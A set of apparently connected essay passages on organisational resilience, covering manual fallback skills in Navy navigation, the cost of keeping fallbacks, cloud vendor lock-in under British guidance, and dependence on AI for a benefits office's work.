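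The Navy has now lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks to seven, and the commander of its surface ships has ordered crews to practise on every open-ocean crossing. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026) reports a 17% rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors. The course's own instructors supplied that figure, and passing the course doesn't show that a sailor can find a ship's position in bad weather. But the instructors reasonably point out that in everyday work, sailors who have learned the old method are more likely to notice when the electronic display looks wrong.

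The objection that an unused fallback decays is correct, and the decay affects whether the fallback is worth its cost. If the benefits office dropped its exercises, the fallback would cost 1.85 million a year instead of 2 million. But if the fallback then worked so badly that a forced exit cost 45 million instead of 15 million, the break-even point would rise from 4.4% to 12.3%, and the office would probably be better off without a fallback.

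### When is lock-in worth accepting?

According to the British guidance on cloud computing, the advantages of being locked in can often outweigh the disadvantages. A team that uses a provider's special services can work faster, leave routine maintenance to the provider, and build something simpler. If it avoids those services, it may end up renting little more than basic computers and lose features such as automatic security updates.

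The guidance recommends comparing how valuable a service is with how easily the organisation could move it elsewhere. It suggests that a ready-made language model may be worth using even if it isn't very portable, because the alternative is to build and train one. Its example of a poor choice is an obscure storage service that has one handy feature but doesn't use common standards. The organisation would find it harder to leave, and would gain little because popular rivals are nearly as good.

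Bright and colleagues are more optimistic about avoiding lock-in. They argue that military programmes have stayed independent of suppliers without becoming less effective, and cite a Pentagon project that connected data from different systems regardless of who made them. But a few successful programmes don't show what programmes in general lose by staying independent, and the British guidance seems right that there is usually some loss.

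Their own example of the danger can support either side. In 2021 the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's rival product would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more. If its estimate was right, staying was cheaper. Any mistake came years earlier, when the department could have kept its switching costs down, though the software may have been worth those costs. If the estimate was wrong, the department wasted money because it had never tested what leaving would involve.

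The British guidance is about suppliers, but similar reasoning applies to dependence on AI itself. The panel that reviewed Britain's air traffic failure likewise judged that extra staff weren't worth their cost. If the benefits office uses AI to translate its leaflets, it can let its staff lose that skill and wait out any interruption. It has a much stronger reason to pay for people who can handle the 250 urgent claims.
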